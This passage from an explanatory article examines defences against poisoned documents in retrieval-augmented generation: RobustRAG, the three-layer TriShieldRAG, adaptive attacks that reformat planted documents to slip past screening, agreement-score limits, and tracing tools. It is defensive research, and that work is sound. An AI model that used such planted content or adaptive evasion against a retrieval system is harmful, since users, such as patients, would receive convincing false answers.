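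The 24-point loss on HotpotQA is easier to explain, because its questions often require combining facts from separate passages. Suppose one page states that the painkiller blocks an enzyme, and another states that this enzyme breaks down the blood-pressure tablet. Together they show that the tablet could build up in the patient's body, but a model that reads either page alone can only reply that it doesn't know. Reading passages in larger groups helps. On current-events questions, the version that combines probabilities lost seven points of accuracy when it read passages singly and none when it read them in groups of three. But ten passages make only four such groups, and one planted passage can spoil a whole group, so the guarantee becomes weaker. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and protecting each separately, but they leave this to future work.

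Longer answers can also get worse, because keywords contain little detail. When Llama-2-7B wrote short biographies, an automatic judge scored them 71.8 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 62.2 with the keyword version, and 70.6 with the version that combines probabilities.

In a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, Choudhary and colleagues found that RobustRAG often stopped more attacks than their filter but gave fewer correct answers. Running the filter before RobustRAG stopped more attacks and gave more correct answers than RobustRAG alone in all 18 settings they tried. Operators may therefore do better using both than choosing one.

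Comparisons by people who didn't develop any of the defences would be more convincing. Mohanty and colleagues cite one such benchmark, covering 13 attacks and seven defences. In that benchmark, planted content still worked against most of the advanced RAG designs tested, and resistance depended heavily on the language model.

### Three layers against an attacker who adapts

Combining defences seems attractive because a planted document would have to get past all of them. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG to test this idea. It has three layers:

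- The first screens each document before it enters the index, looking for repetitive wording and surface patterns typical of known attacks.
- The second scores the retrieved passages for trust and drops the lowest. The score combines the source label (45%), agreement with the other passages (35%) and relevance to the question (20%).
- The third gives the remaining passages to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, and accepts an answer if at least two of the models agree. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and holds one more vote.

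The researchers used PoisonedRAG's planted documents, five for each of 100 questions. They then simulated an attacker who knew how the first layer worked and reformatted the documents without changing their false claims. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Defence | Natural Questions, original attack | Natural Questions, adaptive attack | HotpotQA, original attack | HotpotQA, adaptive attack |
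|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 56 | 89 | 86 |
| Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77 | 56 | 85 | 85 |
| TriShieldRAG | 1 | 62 | 10 | 85 |

On Natural Questions, the first layer caused nearly all of the drop from 79% to 1% by blocking the planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions. Every planted document scored exactly 0.5, the minimum for blocking, because of one formatting feature. Once the attacker removed that feature, the first layer blocked none of the 500 planted documents in any of the three collections.

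The other two layers then gave no measurable protection. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate was six points higher with the defence than without it, a difference larger than the variation between repeated runs. On HotpotQA, the difference was one point, which is within that variation.

Mohanty and colleagues' conclusion that the defence is useless against an attacker who adapts is slightly too harsh, because reformatting the documents also made them less effective. Without the defence, an attacker would use the original documents and succeed 79% of the time on Natural Questions. With it, the better of the two attacks succeeds 62% of the time. The defence lowered this attacker's success rate by 17 points on Natural Questions and four on HotpotQA, far less than the drop to 1%. A more determined attacker would probably recover some of that loss, since this one wrote no new text and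 never used the retriever.

Defences in other areas of machine-learning security have failed in the same way. Mohanty and colleagues cite a review of nine defences accepted at a single conference, seven of which failed against attacks tailored to them. They also note that the developers of two newer poisoning detectors, FilterRAG and RevPRAG, have not tested them against an attacker who adapts. By contrast, the developers of a defence that Tran and colleagues call RAGGuard report that it resists strong adaptive attacks. It retrieves a larger pool of passages before filtering them, which reduces the share that are planted. Mohanty and colleagues find that result hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG's success against larger pools.

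### Why the layers failed together

The second and third layers both depend on the retrieved passages as a group. The second layer measures agreement by pooling all the passages' words and calculating how much of each passage's wording also appears in the others. If several planted documents repeat the same claim, they can score higher than the genuine passages. The third layer then receives mostly false passages.

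The experiment gave the defence an unrealistic advantage because the planted documents carried a label marking them as poisoned. This label put genuine passages 0.18 points ahead on the trust score. Even so, when four of the five passages were planted, a planted one ranked first for 32% of Natural Questions and 63% of HotpotQA questions.

Mohanty and colleagues tested the last two layers separately from the search by choosing how many of the five passages were planted. The table shows their results on Natural Questions with the reformatted documents.

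| Planted passages out of five | Attack success (%) | Average agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99 | 0.96 |

The models agreed about as strongly when every passage was false as when every passage was genuine. Three companies had trained them on different data, but all three models read the same text, so they made the same mistake. Their agreement showed only that the passages were consistent with each other. In some cases with both false and genuine passages, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

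RobustRAG's votes are more independent than TriShieldRAG's because each comes from a different passage. One planted passage can change one vote in ten in RobustRAG, but it can influence all three votes in TriShieldRAG. RobustRAG would still fail if all the passages were planted.

The reason the defence made things worse on Natural Questions is less clear. Mohanty and colleagues attribute it to the second vote, arguing that it discards a genuine passage because the planted ones now look more trustworthy. But in their controlled test, the second vote never discarded a genuine passage when three or more of the five passages were planted. It did so most often when there was no attack, on 11 of the 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently. Ordinary users therefore lose some genuine passages, and they also wait for three to six model calls instead of one.

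### How much poison the system could tolerate

Mohanty and colleagues measured what share of the passages had to be planted before false passages began to get higher agreement scores than genuine ones. The share was 0.21 on Natural Questions, 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS-MARCO. The Natural Questions figure was stable, at 0.209 for one half of the questions and 0.219 for the other. They had expected the score to work until half of the passages were planted, as a simple count of documents would suggest.

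They attribute this to the score counting shared words rather than documents. Planted passages written to support one claim share more words with each other than passages by unrelated authors do, so they can dominate the pooled text even when they are not a majority.

This is probably only part of the answer. With five passages, the planted share can only be 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so a limit of 0.21 implies that a single planted document already scored about as well as the genuine ones. That document had no other planted documents to agree with, but it may have scored well because it addressed the question directly and so used the words that the genuine passages share.

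The researchers also tried to predict the limit from the similarity among the planted passages and among the genuine ones. They expected a value below 0.21 for MS-MARCO, but measured 0.56 and rejected their formula. They had assumed that web pages would vary more than Wikipedia articles, but MS-MARCO's short passages share a lot of standard wording, which probably helped the genuine ones agree. An operator therefore has to measure the limit for each collection.

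An operator who tunes the search index for speed could also weaken the defence without noticing. Large indexes use approximate search, which is faster than exact search but misses some relevant passages. At the fastest setting that Mohanty and colleagues tested, it found only 72% of the passages that an exact search would return. If it misses genuine passages but still finds the planted one, a planted share of 0.20 rises to about 0.26, which is above the limit for Natural Questions.

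### Finding the document after a bad answer

If a planted document gets through, the operator can still trace the bad answer to the document and delete it. Tran and colleagues describe a tool, RAGForensics, that searches for the responsible document by examining each document's rank, its relevance and how much the answer depended on it. Mohanty and colleagues add that the tool repeats its search with the help of a language model. Other tools, such as ContextCite, trace an answer to parts of the supplied text. AttnTrace does this with less computation by using attention weights.

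Tracing has an advantage over screening because the investigator already knows which answer was wrong and can look for the passages that support the false claim. Screening means judging every document without knowing what an attacker wants. If the index keeps provenance records, the operator can also see who submitted a poisoned document and check their other contributions.

But someone has to notice the mistake first. A patient who receives a convincing false reassurance may never report it, and Tran and colleagues describe tracing tools as largely diagnostic rather than preventive. On the open web, the operator can only block the page, not delete it. Even in a private index, deleting a document may not be enough, because some systems store answers to common questions to save time. Mohanty and colleagues warn that a stored false answer can outlast the document that caused it. The operator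 would have to clear those answers too, or the next patient could receive the same advice.
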